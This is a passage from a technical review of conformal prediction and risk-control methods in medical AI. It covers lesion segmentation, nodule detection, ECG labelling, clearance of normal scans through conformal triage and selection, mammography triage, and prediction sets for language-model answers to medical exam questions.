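Some losses violate the condition that a larger set never increases the loss. For example, a hospital might add a penalty to the loss for every unnecessary biopsy. For a patient with an ordinary mole, a larger set may add melanoma, lead to a biopsy and increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the average loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose.

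If a patient's loss can rise as λ increases, the guarantee can fail. One repair replaces each patient's loss at λ with the highest loss that patient would have at λ or any larger value. This restores the guarantee, but if the loss function penalizes unnecessary biopsies heavily, the highest loss may stay above α for every λ. A second repair applies the same correction to the average loss instead. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), this avoids adding up every patient's worst case, but the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the loss remains under control if adding one case to the calibration data barely changes the choice of λ. This condition always holds when losses never rise with λ, and it can sometimes hold when they do.

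### Missing part of a lesion

In segmentation, a model marks the pixels of an image that belong to a lesion, so the prediction set is a region of the image. The usual loss is the share of the lesion's pixels outside the region, and a larger λ includes pixels with lower probabilities. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied this to images of polyps in the gut, using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. With α = 0.10, the regions missed 9.87% of the polyp pixels on average, and this figure varied by 1.1 percentage points over 1,000 random splits.

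An average miss rate of 10% can mean that the region omits the edge of every polyp, or that it omits one polyp in ten completely. Missing the edges is harmless in a screening examination, where the doctor only needs to notice the polyp, but missing a whole polyp is not. A surgeon planning where to cut may care more about the edges. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (2025) offers a guarantee closer to a per-scan limit. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 10% of the lesion, and the share missed stays below it with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

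Marking more pixels also means marking more healthy tissue. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) retrained a polyp model with the calibration step built into the training, which cut the share of wrongly marked pixels by 23% to 42% at the same limits on missed pixels. *Controlling False Positives in Image Segmentation via Conformal Prediction* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) controls wrongly marked pixels rather than missed ones by shrinking the region until it contains few healthy pixels, which suits procedures where the main danger is treating healthy tissue. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) aims to limit the share of errors that carry no warning, with separate limits for pixels near the predicted outline and far from it.

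### Missed lung nodules

Nodules are small round spots in the lung that can be early cancers. A detection model proposes boxes on a CT scan, each with a confidence value, and the set is every box whose confidence is above a cutoff. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024) defined the loss as the share of a scan's nodules that no box in the set touches.

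This differs from the usual way of evaluating such systems, which pools the nodules from all scans. If a model finds 9 of 10 nodules in one patient and 1 of 2 in another, its pooled sensitivity is 10/12, or 83%, but its average sensitivity per patient is 70%. Pooling gives more weight to patients with many nodules, so poor results in a patient with only one or two can go unnoticed.

Four radiologists had read each scan in the data, and they often disagreed. At least one of them marked 2,669 spots as nodules of 3 mm or more, but all four marked only 928. Hulsman and colleagues used a model trained on nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. They then calibrated and tested it on other scans under four definitions of a true nodule, with a 90% target for sensitivity, and compared the results with a fixed cutoff of 0.5:

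| Radiologists who marked the nodule | Sensitivity, fixed cutoff | False positives per scan | Sensitivity, risk control | False positives per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 71.3% | 1.7 | 90.7% | 118.4 |
| At least two | 83.4% | 2.1 | 90.7% | 14.2 |
| At least three | 90.3% | 1.7 | 91.4% | 2.3 |
| All four | 90.6% | 2.0 | 91.4% | 2.8 |

Risk control reached its target under every definition of a nodule, but with 118 false positives per scan the output is useless to a radiologist. When at least three radiologists had to agree, it produced 2.3 false positives per scan, within the range of one to four at which clinical systems usually operate. But in that case the fixed cutoff already met the target with fewer false positives. Calibration kept sensitivity steady when the definition changed, and the number of boxes was a visible warning that the model could not find the less obvious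 nodules.

The slight excess over 90% comes partly from the formula, which allows an observed loss of at most 8.2% with 49 calibration scans. Hulsman and colleagues also counted a nodule as found if a box overlapped it at all, a lenient criterion that helped every result. All the scans contained at least one nodule, so the false-positive figures may not apply to screening, where many people have none.

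### Missed findings on an electrocardiogram

An electrocardiogram (ECG) can show several abnormalities at once, so covering a single correct label is not enough. *Evidence-Augmented Conformal Risk Control with Verifier-Gated LLM Reporting*, by Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, instead limits the average share of a recording's true findings that the prediction set omits. The study used a public collection of 21,799 recordings with 23 diagnostic categories.

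The observed loss was close to the target throughout, and at α = 0.10 it was 0.100. Lists averaged 4.13 findings at α = 0.05, 2.92 at α = 0.10 and 1.95 at α = 0.20. Pham and colleagues then added evidence from the ten most similar past recordings, which shortened the average list at α = 0.10 from 2.92 to 2.86 findings and raised the loss to 0.102. They describe this improvement as modest.

This loss does not account for how serious an omitted finding is. In a recording with two findings, omitting a heart attack gives a loss of 0.5, and so does omitting a non-specific change. "Normal" is one of the 23 categories, so omitting it for a healthy patient gives a loss of 1, the same as omitting a patient's only abnormality. Only 8 of about 2,200 test recordings showed Wolff–Parkinson–White pattern, an extra electrical pathway that can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Missing all eight would raise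 the average loss by less than 0.4 percentage points. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that findings differ in their consequences and leave separate targets for each diagnosis to future work.

### Errors in the action

A patient may be sent home even when the prediction set contains melanoma, so *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) measures harm by the action that follows from the set. A severe-action error occurs when a patient with a severe disease receives an action that clinicians have declared harmful, such as routine follow-up for melanoma. The error rate is the share of patients with severe disease who receive such an action, so including more healthy patients cannot lower it.

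Li and Yu's method builds on an earlier one that uses a table of costs to choose a prediction set and an action together. They add a penalty for harmful actions when the model assigns a high probability to severe disease. They vary the strength of the penalty and the size of the sets to get many candidate policies, then use separate calibration cases to check each policy's coverage and how often it leads to harmful actions in severe cases. They certify a claim such as "at most 5% of severe cases receive a harmful action" only if a statistical upper limit on the error rate, adjusted for the number of checks, is below 5%.

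They tested this on chest X-rays that included COVID-19, on skin images from the ISIC 2019 collection, and on retinal photographs from a different source than the model's training data. The table gives averages over ten calibration splits, with a rule that never chooses the harmful action for comparison:

| Task | Rule | Severe-action errors | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Without the penalty | 4.68% | 0.391 |
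| | With the penalty | 0.54% | 1.181 |
| | Never the harmful action | 0% | 2.935 |
| Skin images | Without the penalty | 1.84% | 1.478 |
| | With the penalty | 0.66% | 1.530 |
| | Never the harmful action | 0% | 1.249 |
| Retinal photographs | Without the penalty | 0% | 1.514 |
| | With the penalty | 0% | 1.705 |
| | Never the harmful action | 0% | 1.415 |

For the chest X-rays, the penalty cut severe-action errors to about a ninth, at a much lower cost than the cautious rule. For the skin images, the cautious rule was safer and had a lower cost, so the clinicians' cost table gives no reason to prefer the new method there. For the retinal photographs, the cautious rule had a lower cost and was equally safe. The sets contained on average 6.2 of the eight skin diagnoses and 4.4 of the five retinopathy grades, so they did little to narrow the diagnosis.

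Claims at the 5% level passed for the chest X-rays and the skin images. The skin policy that passed did not use the new penalty. A separate claim for squamous cell carcinoma, a rarer skin cancer, failed despite no errors among its 42 cases, because the upper limit was still 21.6%. No claim passed for the retinal photographs, and no claim passed at the 1% level in any task.

The main obstacle at 1% was the number of severe cases. If the true error rate were 1%, a sample of n severe cases would contain no errors with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 cases. Li and Yu needed far more because they tested up to 2,394 policies, each on several claims, and had to allow for the chance that one would pass by luck.

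| Task | Severe cases available | Needed for 1% | Needed for 2% | Needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 366 | 1,233 | 614 | 242 |
| Skin images | 344 | 1,015 | 505 | 199 |
| Retinal photographs | 65 | 918 | 457 | 180 |

These numbers apply only if no errors occur. Testing only one policy, fixed in advance, would reduce the chest X-ray requirement from 1,233 to 459, still more than the 366 available. The policy chosen for the X-rays also made two errors, so a somewhat larger sample might not have been enough. The next section discusses similar shortages of data for limiting errors among patients whom a system clears without a human reading.

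### Who sets the weights

In Li and Yu's study, two dermatologists, two ophthalmologists and one respiratory doctor chose the actions, the definitions of harm and the costs. The respiratory doctor alone set the costs for the chest X-rays. No patients took part. Li and Yu took the 1% limit from research on the risk that doctors accept when they discharge patients with chest pain. They note that nobody has validated the costs as measures of clinical value.

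Numbers that look sensible one by one can have surprising implications. These are the dermatologists' costs for melanoma and for an ordinary mole:

| | Routine follow-up | Referral | Biopsy | Urgent specialist care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary mole | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

If these are the only two possibilities and p is the probability of melanoma, routine follow-up costs 10p on average and referral costs 4p + (1−p). Routine follow-up has the lower average cost when p is below 1/7, so a doctor who minimised average cost would send a patient with a 14% chance of melanoma to routine follow-up. The dermatologists probably did not intend this. If the 10 were a 5, routine follow-up would have the lowest average cost of any action up to a probability of 43%. Li and Yu's method works from prediction sets and is more cautious than this, but it can also be sensitive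 to the costs. When they halved the costs of harmful actions for severe chest X-ray cases, no policy kept the observed error rate below 1%, and the average error rate rose to 3.05%. Doubling the costs made almost no difference.

The weights can also apply to the contents of the set. In *Utility-Directed Conformal Prediction*, Cortes-Gomez, Patiño and colleagues (2024) keep the ordinary coverage guarantee and look for the sets with the lowest loss for the user. Unlike conformal risk control, their method does not limit the loss, so the loss may rise or fall as sets grow.

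In the simplest version, each diagnosis has a cost of being listed, such as the expense and discomfort of the test for it. A diagnosis enters the set if its probability divided by its cost passes a threshold set from the calibration cases. A diagnosis with a probability of 0.30 and a cost of 1 has a ratio of 0.30, while one with a probability of 0.10 and a cost of 0.25 has a ratio of 0.40, so the less likely diagnosis enters first. The cost applies to listing a diagnosis, not to missing it, so a dangerous disease that requires an expensive test would be among the first to drop out, and the average coverage guarantee would not prevent that. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues assigned the costs at random in their experiments on this version, so the results show that the method lowers a given cost but provide little evidence about clinical priorities.

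A second version tends to put similar diagnoses in the same set, because similar diseases often need similar tests and treatment. Cortes-Gomez and colleagues applied it to the collection of 16,577 skin photographs described earlier. For one patient with squamous cell carcinoma, the standard set had nine diagnoses, some benign, some malignant and some not tumours. The new set had five, all malignant. Such a set is easier to act on, although the doctor no longer sees the benign alternatives.

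That example is not typical. In a test restricted to the 49 conditions the model recognised best, 84% of this method's sets contained ten or more diagnoses, compared with 72% of the standard sets. Another version, which adds a cost penalty to the APS score, reduced the share to 45%. The model was right about only half of these photographs, so most patients still got a long list.

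## Clearing normal cases without a human reading

Most screening images show no disease. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* cites estimates that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays are abnormal, so radiologists spend most of their time reading normal ones. Software could sign off some scans as normal and send the rest to a radiologist. A hospital that allows this needs a limit on how often the software clears someone who is ill.

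### Two error rates

Of 1,000 scans, 20 show disease. The software clears 500 scans, and 2 of those show disease. Two error rates describe this result:

- **Disease among cleared scans** is 2/500, or 0.4%. Subtracting it from 100% gives the negative predictive value, 99.6%.
- **The share of diseased patients cleared** is 2/20, or 10%. Subtracting it from 100% gives the sensitivity, 90%.

Suppose 1,000 patients are each scanned once, 2% of them have the disease, and half of the scans are cleared without a human reading. If 0.4% of the cleared scans come from diseased patients, then two of the 20 diseased patients were cleared, or 10%. A vendor can correctly quote 0.4% and a critic 10%, because both rates count the same two patients. The share of diseased patients cleared equals the disease rate among cleared scans, times the share of scans cleared, divided by the prevalence, which here is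 0.4% × 50% / 2% = 10%.

When disease is rare, a low disease rate among cleared scans is easy to achieve. If about 2% of 1,000 scans show disease, clearing 500 at random would give a rate of about 2%, and so would clearing all 1,000, which would miss every diseased patient. A limit on this rate is therefore useful only if it is well below the prevalence.

In the lung cancer audit by Li and colleagues, 39.0% of the deaths were among patients who skipped review under the rule. The rule looks modestly successful when judged by the death rate among those patients, which was 14.8% within two years, compared with 22.8% for the whole group.

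### Why one-label sets are not enough

Clearing every scan whose prediction set contains only "normal" could miss every diseased patient, even if overall coverage meets its target. The same problem arises with the rare diseases discussed earlier.

Coverage does not limit the disease rate among cleared scans either, because the misses can cluster in the one-label sets. If the software clears only 50 of the 1,000 scans and 20 of those 50 are diseased, 40% of the clearances are wrong, but coverage can still be 98%.

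In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) measured how often prediction sets containing only "active" were wrong in drug discovery, using molecules of which 3% were active against HIV. At 90% coverage, about 80% of the molecules with such sets were inactive, and at 99% coverage more than 35% still were. Clearing normal scans selects the common label instead of the rare one, so a smaller share of the selections would usually be wrong, but the coverage guarantee does not ensure this.

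### Limiting the share of diseased patients cleared

A separate threshold for the diseased label, as described in the section on rare diagnoses, limits the share of diseased patients who are cleared. *OraRefer* (Mukherjee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to oral cancer screening, using 3,000 smartphone photographs of 714 patients at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka. Of these patients, 381 had cancer or a condition that can precede it. Because clinics make referral decisions per patient, the model combines all of a patient's photographs with risk factors such as smoking into one score.

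The cutoff depends only on the scores of the diseased calibration patients. With 61 of them, it is the third-lowest score, and the clinic refers everyone who scores at least that high. The clinic can then be 95% sure of catching at least 90% of diseased patients, by the same binomial calculation as for a single calibration sample. This guarantee requires at least 29 diseased calibration patients.

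The cutoff caught 95% of the diseased patients, including 58 of the 61 with cancer, but it referred 69% of all patients. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested a version with separate thresholds for each label and a 5% error rate. It referred 29% of patients, sent 39% to a clinician for review and returned 32% to routine care. The group returned to routine care included 5.1% of the diseased patients, close to the 5% target.

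More than half the patients in this study had the disease, so by these figures about 8.5% of those returned to routine care were diseased. In a screening programme with 2% prevalence, the same thresholds would give about 0.2%, provided that the diseased and healthy patients resembled those in the study.

### Conformal triage

Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, limit the disease rate among cleared scans. Their algorithm sorts patients into low-risk, high-risk and uncertain groups without building prediction sets:

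1. Collect recent scans with known diagnoses from the hospital that will use the system, and run the model on them.
2. For each possible clearing cutoff, find the calibration scans it would clear, count the diseased ones and compute an upper confidence limit for the disease rate among cleared scans.
3. Choose a cutoff for which this upper limit is no higher than the rate the hospital tolerates, such as 5%.
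4. Choose a cutoff for flagging scans in the same way, with a limit on the share of healthy scans among those flagged.
5. Leave every scan between the two cutoffs to a radiologist.

If the calibration scans represent future patients, each limit holds with a probability the hospital chooses, such as 95%, over random draws of the calibration sample. To make both limits hold together with that probability, the hospital can split the 5% chance of failure between them.

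Sampling error can be large. If the calibration sample has 2 diseased scans among 500 cleared ones, the observed rate is 0.4%, but the 95% upper limit is 1.3%, not far below the 2% that would result from clearing scans at random. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 0.4%, the hospital would need 748 cleared calibration scans with no disease.

The test used a head CT model from Massachusetts General Hospital. Its developers trained it to find bleeding inside the skull, but it also picked up tumours and other serious abnormalities. Angelopoulos and colleagues had 9,122 consecutive exams, labelled from the radiologists' reports, and used 3,000 of them to fit the triage algorithm. They aimed for at least 90% of flagged scans to be abnormal and at least 95% of cleared scans to be normal. The triage algorithm left 14% of scans uncertain and gave 8 false alarms, or 5% of its flags. A single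 cutoff with the same 95% target for cleared scans gave 233 false alarms, or 45% of its flags.

These percentages imply that the number of flagged scans fell from about 520 to 160, and the number flagged correctly from about 285 to 150. Roughly half of the abnormal scans that the single cutoff had flagged were therefore no longer flagged. Most of them may have gone to the uncertain group, where a radiologist would still read them, but they would no longer be at the front of the queue.

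On another 827 exams, which a senior neuroradiologist had carefully labelled, the flagged group stayed within its limit but the cleared group did not. Angelopoulos and colleagues attribute this to the calibration labels, which came from routine reports. These reports miss some abnormalities, so some abnormal scans were labelled as normal, which made clearing look safer than it was.

The paper sometimes calls the disease rate among cleared scans the "false negative rate", which usually means the share of diseased patients missed. It also suggests that a system held to a strict limit on this rate will identify most of the healthy scans, but a system can meet such a limit by clearing only a handful of obviously normal scans.

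### Conformal selection

Jin and Candès limit the average share of wrong selections, known as the false discovery rate. Their method, conformal selection, can pick promising drugs, but they also suggest using it to filter out low-risk patients while limiting the share of high-risk patients among them. Applied to scans, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on n calibration scans with known diagnoses and on m new scans, and score each scan by how normal it looks.
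2. For each new scan, count the diseased calibration scans that look at least as normal. Add 1 and divide by n+1 to get the scan's p-value.
3. Choose q, the average share of wrong clearances to tolerate. Sort the new scans by p-value, smallest first, and find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most qk/m.
4. Clear the first k scans, or none if no k qualifies.

Steps 3 and 4 are the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which statisticians introduced in 1995 for testing many hypotheses at once. In an invented example, there are 1,999 calibration scans, 40 of them diseased, and 1,000 new scans, and q is 0.5%:

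| New scan, ranked from most normal | Diseased calibration scans that look at least as normal | p-value | Limit qk/m | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100th | 0 | 0.05% | 0.05% | yes |
| 300th | 3 | 0.20% | 0.15% | no |
| 500th | 4 | 0.25% | 0.25% | yes |
| 600th | 6 | 0.35% | 0.30% | no |
| 1,000th | 40 | 2.05% | 0.50% | no |

If the 500th scan is the last one within its limit, the software clears the first 500 scans. These include the 300th, even though it exceeds its own limit, because the software clears every scan up to the last one within its limit.

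The p-value of 0.25% estimates the chance that a scan is diseased and also looks as normal as the 500th. The rate among diseased scans alone is higher. Four of the 40 diseased calibration scans look that normal, so the software would clear about 10% of diseased patients.

The rule works because the chance that a new scan is diseased and has a p-value of at most t is no more than t. If the software clears every one of m new scans with a p-value up to t, it makes at most mt wrong clearances on average. If it clears k scans, the share of wrong clearances is at most about mt/k, which is at most q when t is at most qk/m. This argument is approximate because k depends on the data and all the p-values use the same calibration scans. Jin and Candès prove that the limit still holds for samples of any size if the calibration scans and new scans are exchangeable.

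The rule needs a batch of scans, and whether it clears one scan depends on the others. That suits a screening programme, which can collect a day's mammograms, better than an emergency department.

When software clears the easy scans, the remaining ones are harder. If prediction sets cover 90% of all patients and 99% of the half whom the software clears, they cover only 81% of the other half. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) gives a method for building prediction sets whose coverage holds among cases selected by a rule such as Benjamini–Hochberg.

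Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) describes a method that uses conformal selection to choose patients for immediate action, with a limit on wrong calls, and gives everyone else a prediction set. It calibrates these sets only on patients whom the same rule would have deferred. In one test, the aim was to find brain tumours with an IDH mutation while keeping wrong calls to at most 5%. Conformal selection was wrong in 4.6% of its calls, and standard conformal sets in 9.6%. In another test, on 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, but conformal selection allowed action on about 119 patients instead of 98.

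### Approving reports that a model has written

Some models write a whole radiology report instead of giving a label. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) uses conformal selection to decide which of these reports to approve. The method starts with scans that already have a radiologist's report, has the model write its own report for each, and records whether the two agree. Part of this data trains a second model to predict agreement, and the rest serves as calibration cases. A new report's p-value is based on how many calibration reports that disagreed with the radiologist's had a predicted agreement at least as high as its own. The Benjamini–Hochberg rule then picks the reports to approve, and the others go to a human expert.

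The second model judges whether a report is reliable mainly by the similarity between several versions that the first model writes. In tests on chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, the share of approved reports that disagreed with the radiologist's stayed at or below the target on average, and about 500 scans with known reports were enough for the method to work well. In a test on general knowledge questions, Gui and colleagues tried approving answers according to the language model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. These estimates were too high, and the error rate exceeded the target.

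For the X-rays, Gui and colleagues counted a report as agreeing with the radiologist's if at least 12 of 14 findings matched, according to software that extracts findings from text. An approved report could therefore omit a dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung, and still count as agreeing if it was otherwise correct. Gui and colleagues note that the software's assessments can differ from those of human readers, and suggest repeating the test with human evaluations.

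### Clearing mammograms

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, made clearance part of the training of a breast cancer model. Training repeatedly recalculates the clearing cutoff and penalises the model when an image with cancer scores close to it. The software clears a woman's exam only if all her images score below the cutoff. They also count exams rather than images in their statistics, because images of the same woman are not independent.

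They set targets for the share of cancers that the software must leave for a radiologist, and measured how many exams it could clear:

| Dataset | Exams | Cancers | Cleared at the 98% target | Cleared at the 95% target | Cleared after standard training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 5,997 | 149 | 19.7% | 21.7% | neither target met |
| RSNA (United States and Australia) | 11,913 | 486 | 14.3% | 19.7% | 7.0% and 13.5% |

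A model trained on the RSNA data cleared 13.0% and 19.9% of the Newfoundland exams at the two targets.

Shafie and colleagues also compute a 99% upper limit for the cancer rate among cleared exams. At the 98% target, the software may clear at most 2 of the 149 cancers in the Newfoundland data. If 2 of the roughly 1,184 cleared exams were cancers, the observed rate would be 0.17% and the upper limit about 0.7%, well below the 2.5% cancer rate in the whole dataset. But 0.7% of 1,184 exams is about 8 cancers, or more than 5% of the 149, so the data are compatible with a miss rate more than twice the 2% the target allows.

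Shafie and colleagues cite the randomised MASAI trial, in which AI-supported triage cut radiologists' screen-reading workload by 44% while maintaining the cancer detection rate. They point out that such trials show safety in one population at one cutoff, whereas a hospital can recompute a statistical limit for its own patients. However, MASAI tested triage in a working programme, while their own study is retrospective.

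### Objections

Conformal selection limits the average share of wrong clearances over calibration samples and batches, so the share in a particular batch can be higher. A batch in which the software clears nothing counts as error-free. If that happens half the time, a limit of 0.5% allows an average of 1% in the other batches. The limit also treats all errors alike, which Jin and Candès consider reasonable when the consequences are similar for each selected case. But a missed brain haemorrhage is more serious than a missed benign cyst. The errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients.

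**There are few diseased cases to calibrate on.** As with the severe cases in the previous section, a hospital can have many scans but too few diseased patients. Li and colleagues calculate that at the 22.8% death rate in their study, 55 calibration patients are needed for a 90% chance of including at least nine deaths, the minimum for a finite threshold at 90% coverage. At a prevalence of 2%, the same calculation gives about 650. Conformal selection can run with fewer diseased cases, but its guarantee holds only on average, and results then differ widely between calibration samples.

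**Performance can change after deployment.** If prevalence in the opening example rises from 2% to 6%, and scans of diseased and healthy patients look the same as before, the software still clears 10% of diseased patients, but the disease rate among cleared scans triples to 1.2%. Conformal triage and conformal selection both limit the disease rate among cleared scans, so they need recalibration when prevalence changes. *Multi-Condition Conformal Selection* (2025) mentions a weighted version of conformal selection for changes in the mix of patients. A new scanner can raise both the share of diseased patients cleared and the disease rate among cleared scans.

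*A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) shows that clearing cutoffs with no errors on past cases can still produce errors on new patients. The researchers chose such cutoffs and applied them unchanged to new patients. When checking for cancer during surgery, the software cleared 70.1% of cases, and 2.7% of these clearances were wrong. When classifying tumours after surgery, it cleared 78.8% without an error. The errors in the first task could be due to chance as easily as to drift, because the researchers required zero errors on past cases but added no margin for chance.

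To detect errors after deployment, radiologists can read a random sample of the cleared scans, but at a disease rate of 0.4% they would have to read 2,500 to find about ten diseased patients.

Someone must be responsible when the software clears a patient who has disease, but these guarantees don't settle whether that is the developer, the hospital that chose the limit or the radiologist in charge. Radiologists miss disease too, and a stated limit lets a hospital compare the software's errors with theirs. But a radiologist can point to the image to explain a mistake, while a hospital that relied on the software can only tell the patient that such errors are rare on average.

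Radiologists can also catch cancers that a clearing system would miss. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, the software tagged 262,055 of 461,818 exams as normal, without a conformal guarantee. Radiologists still sent 13,486 of the tagged exams for further discussion, and 45 of these women turned out to have cancer. Without a human reading, the software would have cleared all 45, which is fewer than 2 per 10,000 exams tagged as normal. In the part of the study where radiologists used the software, its warnings about exams they had judged normal led to 204 cancer diagnoses, compared with 20 in women whose exams it had tagged as normal.

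Li and colleagues say that their results do not support letting the software release patients unattended. A smaller step, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also propose, is to use the same cutoffs to decide which scans a radiologist reads first. Radiologists still read every scan, so their total workload stays the same.

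## Lists of diagnoses from language models

The classifiers in the earlier sections choose from a fixed list of diagnoses, so a conformal method can check every candidate against a threshold. A language model instead writes free text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and might describe the same illness as "heart failure", "decompensated HF" or "fluid on the lungs from a weak heart". It could write too many different texts to score them all. Researchers either supply a fixed list by asking multiple-choice questions, or let the model answer several times and use those answers as the candidates.

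### Multiple-choice questions

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested LLaMA-13B, an early open model, on four-option exam questions in 16 subjects, including anatomy, clinical knowledge and professional medicine. They took the model's probabilities that the next token would be A, B, C or D and rescaled them to add up to 1. The model then works like a classifier with four labels, so the basic score, 1 minus the probability, applies unchanged. Because the wording of a prompt affects the answer, they averaged the probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example.

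At a 90% target, average coverage was close to 90% in every subject, and the sets were generally shorter in subjects where the model was more accurate. Coverage fell to about 83% when Kumar and colleagues calibrated on high school computer science and tested on business ethics, but it stayed closer to the target when the two subjects were related, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

Prediction sets can meet their coverage target and still exclude few options. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. At a 90% target, sets from the model Qwen contained on average 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic. Sets from another model, Jais, contained 86% and 89%, close to the 90% needed to reach the target by choosing options at random. Coverage also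 varied by subject. For Qwen in Arabic, it was 78% on the 128 surgery questions and as high as 96% in other subjects.

When a company does not release its model's probabilities, or a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it chooses, a developer can ask the same question many times and use the share of answers that pick each option in place of a probability. The score is one minus that share, so if 17 of 20 answers pick B and 3 pick D, B scores 0.15 and D scores 0.85.

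Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, applied this idea to clinical exam questions, following a method from *Correctness Coverage Evaluation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2025). They drew 20 answers per question, shuffling the four options each time, and aimed for 90% coverage. The three models each had 70 billion parameters, and there were 145 questions from each of six specialties. The table shows coverage, with the mean number of options per set in brackets:

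| Questions | Llama-3.1 (general) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | OpenBioLLM (biomedical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85.5% (1.08) | 93.8% (1.18) | 90.1% (1.40) |
| Cardiology | 83.4% (1.06) | 94.5% (1.21) | 92.4% (1.43) |
| Gastroenterology | 83.4% (1.11) | 91.0% (1.14) | 89.0% (1.38) |
| Infectious diseases | 83.3% (1.08) | 92.4% (1.16) | 86.2% (1.40) |
| Neurology | 85.4% (1.10) | 95.2% (1.21) | 91.0% (1.43) |
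| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 89.7% (1.10) | 93.1% (1.16) | 89.7% (1.32) |
| Paediatrics | 87.6% (1.04) | 96.5% (1.21) | 92.4% (1.42) |
| Diagnosis | 85.2% (1.09) | 95.3% (1.19) | 89.7% (1.44) |
| Diagnostic tests | 86.8% (1.06) | 90.6% (1.09) | 94.3% (1.34) |
| Treatment | 86.8% (1.09) | 92.2% (1.17) | 91.1% (1.34) |
| Definitions | 80.0% (1.00) | 93.3% (1.13) | 86.7% (1.27) |
| Other | 82.6% (1.07) | 91.3% (1.24) | 87.0% (1.37) |

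Much of the variation within a column could be due to chance. With 145 questions, coverage has a standard error of about 2.5 points. There may have been as few as 15 questions about definitions, since the figures for them are all multiples of one fifteenth.

Llama's overall coverage shortfall is too large to be explained by chance in the test questions. Testoni and Calixto attribute it to overconfidence and poor generalisation from the calibration questions. Overconfidence alone should not lower coverage, because the guarantee holds even for bad models. The sampling may be responsible. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, a set built only from those answers cannot include the right one. Llama's sets averaged 1.08 options, so most of them held a single answer.

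*Prune 'n Predict* (2025) uses a model's prediction set to narrow a multiple-choice question. The model then answers again with only the options in the set, so a set of {C, D} leaves two choices. The second answer cannot be right if the set omitted the correct option, so final accuracy cannot exceed coverage.

### Consulting more models when the set is long

*ConfAgents* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses set size to decide whether a question needs a second opinion. One model answers a multiple-choice question, and if its prediction set at a 95% coverage target contains a single option, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, the system runs further copies of the model, one for each relevant specialty. These copies search a medical manual for evidence and send their findings to the first model, which makes the final choice.

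Zhao and colleagues compared this with simpler rules on MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, using the model DeepSeek-V3:

| Rule | Accuracy | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| One model answers once | 65.7% | 7 |
| Consult on every question | 76.5% | 193 |
| Consult when confidence is below a simple cutoff | 67.8% | 110 |
| Consult when the set has more than one option | 75.7% | 66 |

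Consulting selectively was about as accurate as consulting every time, given standard errors of about 3 points, and took a third of the time. The conformal rule's advantage over the simple cutoff is harder to interpret. The conformal rule is also a confidence cutoff, since a set contains one option when only one probability clears the threshold. A better-placed simple cutoff might have done as well.

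The 95% guarantee does not strictly apply either. The system calibrates on the questions in its collection that are most similar to each new question, so the calibration questions and the new one are not exchangeable. As with one-label sets in screening, coverage also does not limit the error rate among the answers that skip consultation. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be unreliable for unusual cases and propose sending the most uncertain ones to a clinician.

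### Sampling until the set is good enough

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, drop the fixed options. Their method builds a set of free-text answers as follows:

1. Draw one answer from the model.
2. Discard it if the model gives it too low a probability, or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it.
3. Stop if a measure of confidence in the whole set passes a cutoff, or after 20 draws. Otherwise return to step 1.

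Quach and colleagues' method uses three cutoffs, for quality, similarity and stopping. They try many combinations of cutoffs on calibration questions and measure the miss rate, which is how often the set contains no acceptable answer. They then use a statistical test, corrected for the number of combinations tested, to keep those with a miss rate below a chosen limit. From these they pick one that gives short sets and few wasted draws. The developer can then be 95% sure, for example, that at least 90% of new questions will get a set with at least one acceptable answer.

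A simplified case shows why the number of draws matters. If each draw has a probability p of being acceptable, independently of the others, the number needed to keep the miss rate at or below ε is

⌈log ε / log(1−p)⌉.

Suppose each independent draw from the model has probability p of giving the correct diagnosis. To have at least a 90% chance (ε = 0.10) of including the correct diagnosis, the list needs 7 draws when p = 0.30 and 45 when p = 0.05, and 45 is more than the method allows. In practice p is unknown and differs between questions, so the method has to rely on a calibrated stopping rule.

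Quach and colleagues tested the method on general knowledge questions, news summaries and chest X-ray reports. The average miss rate stayed at or below the limit in all three. For the general knowledge questions, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop drawing answers cut the set size by more than half, compared with a fixed number of draws. For the longer texts, including the X-ray reports, the two approaches gave sets of similar size.

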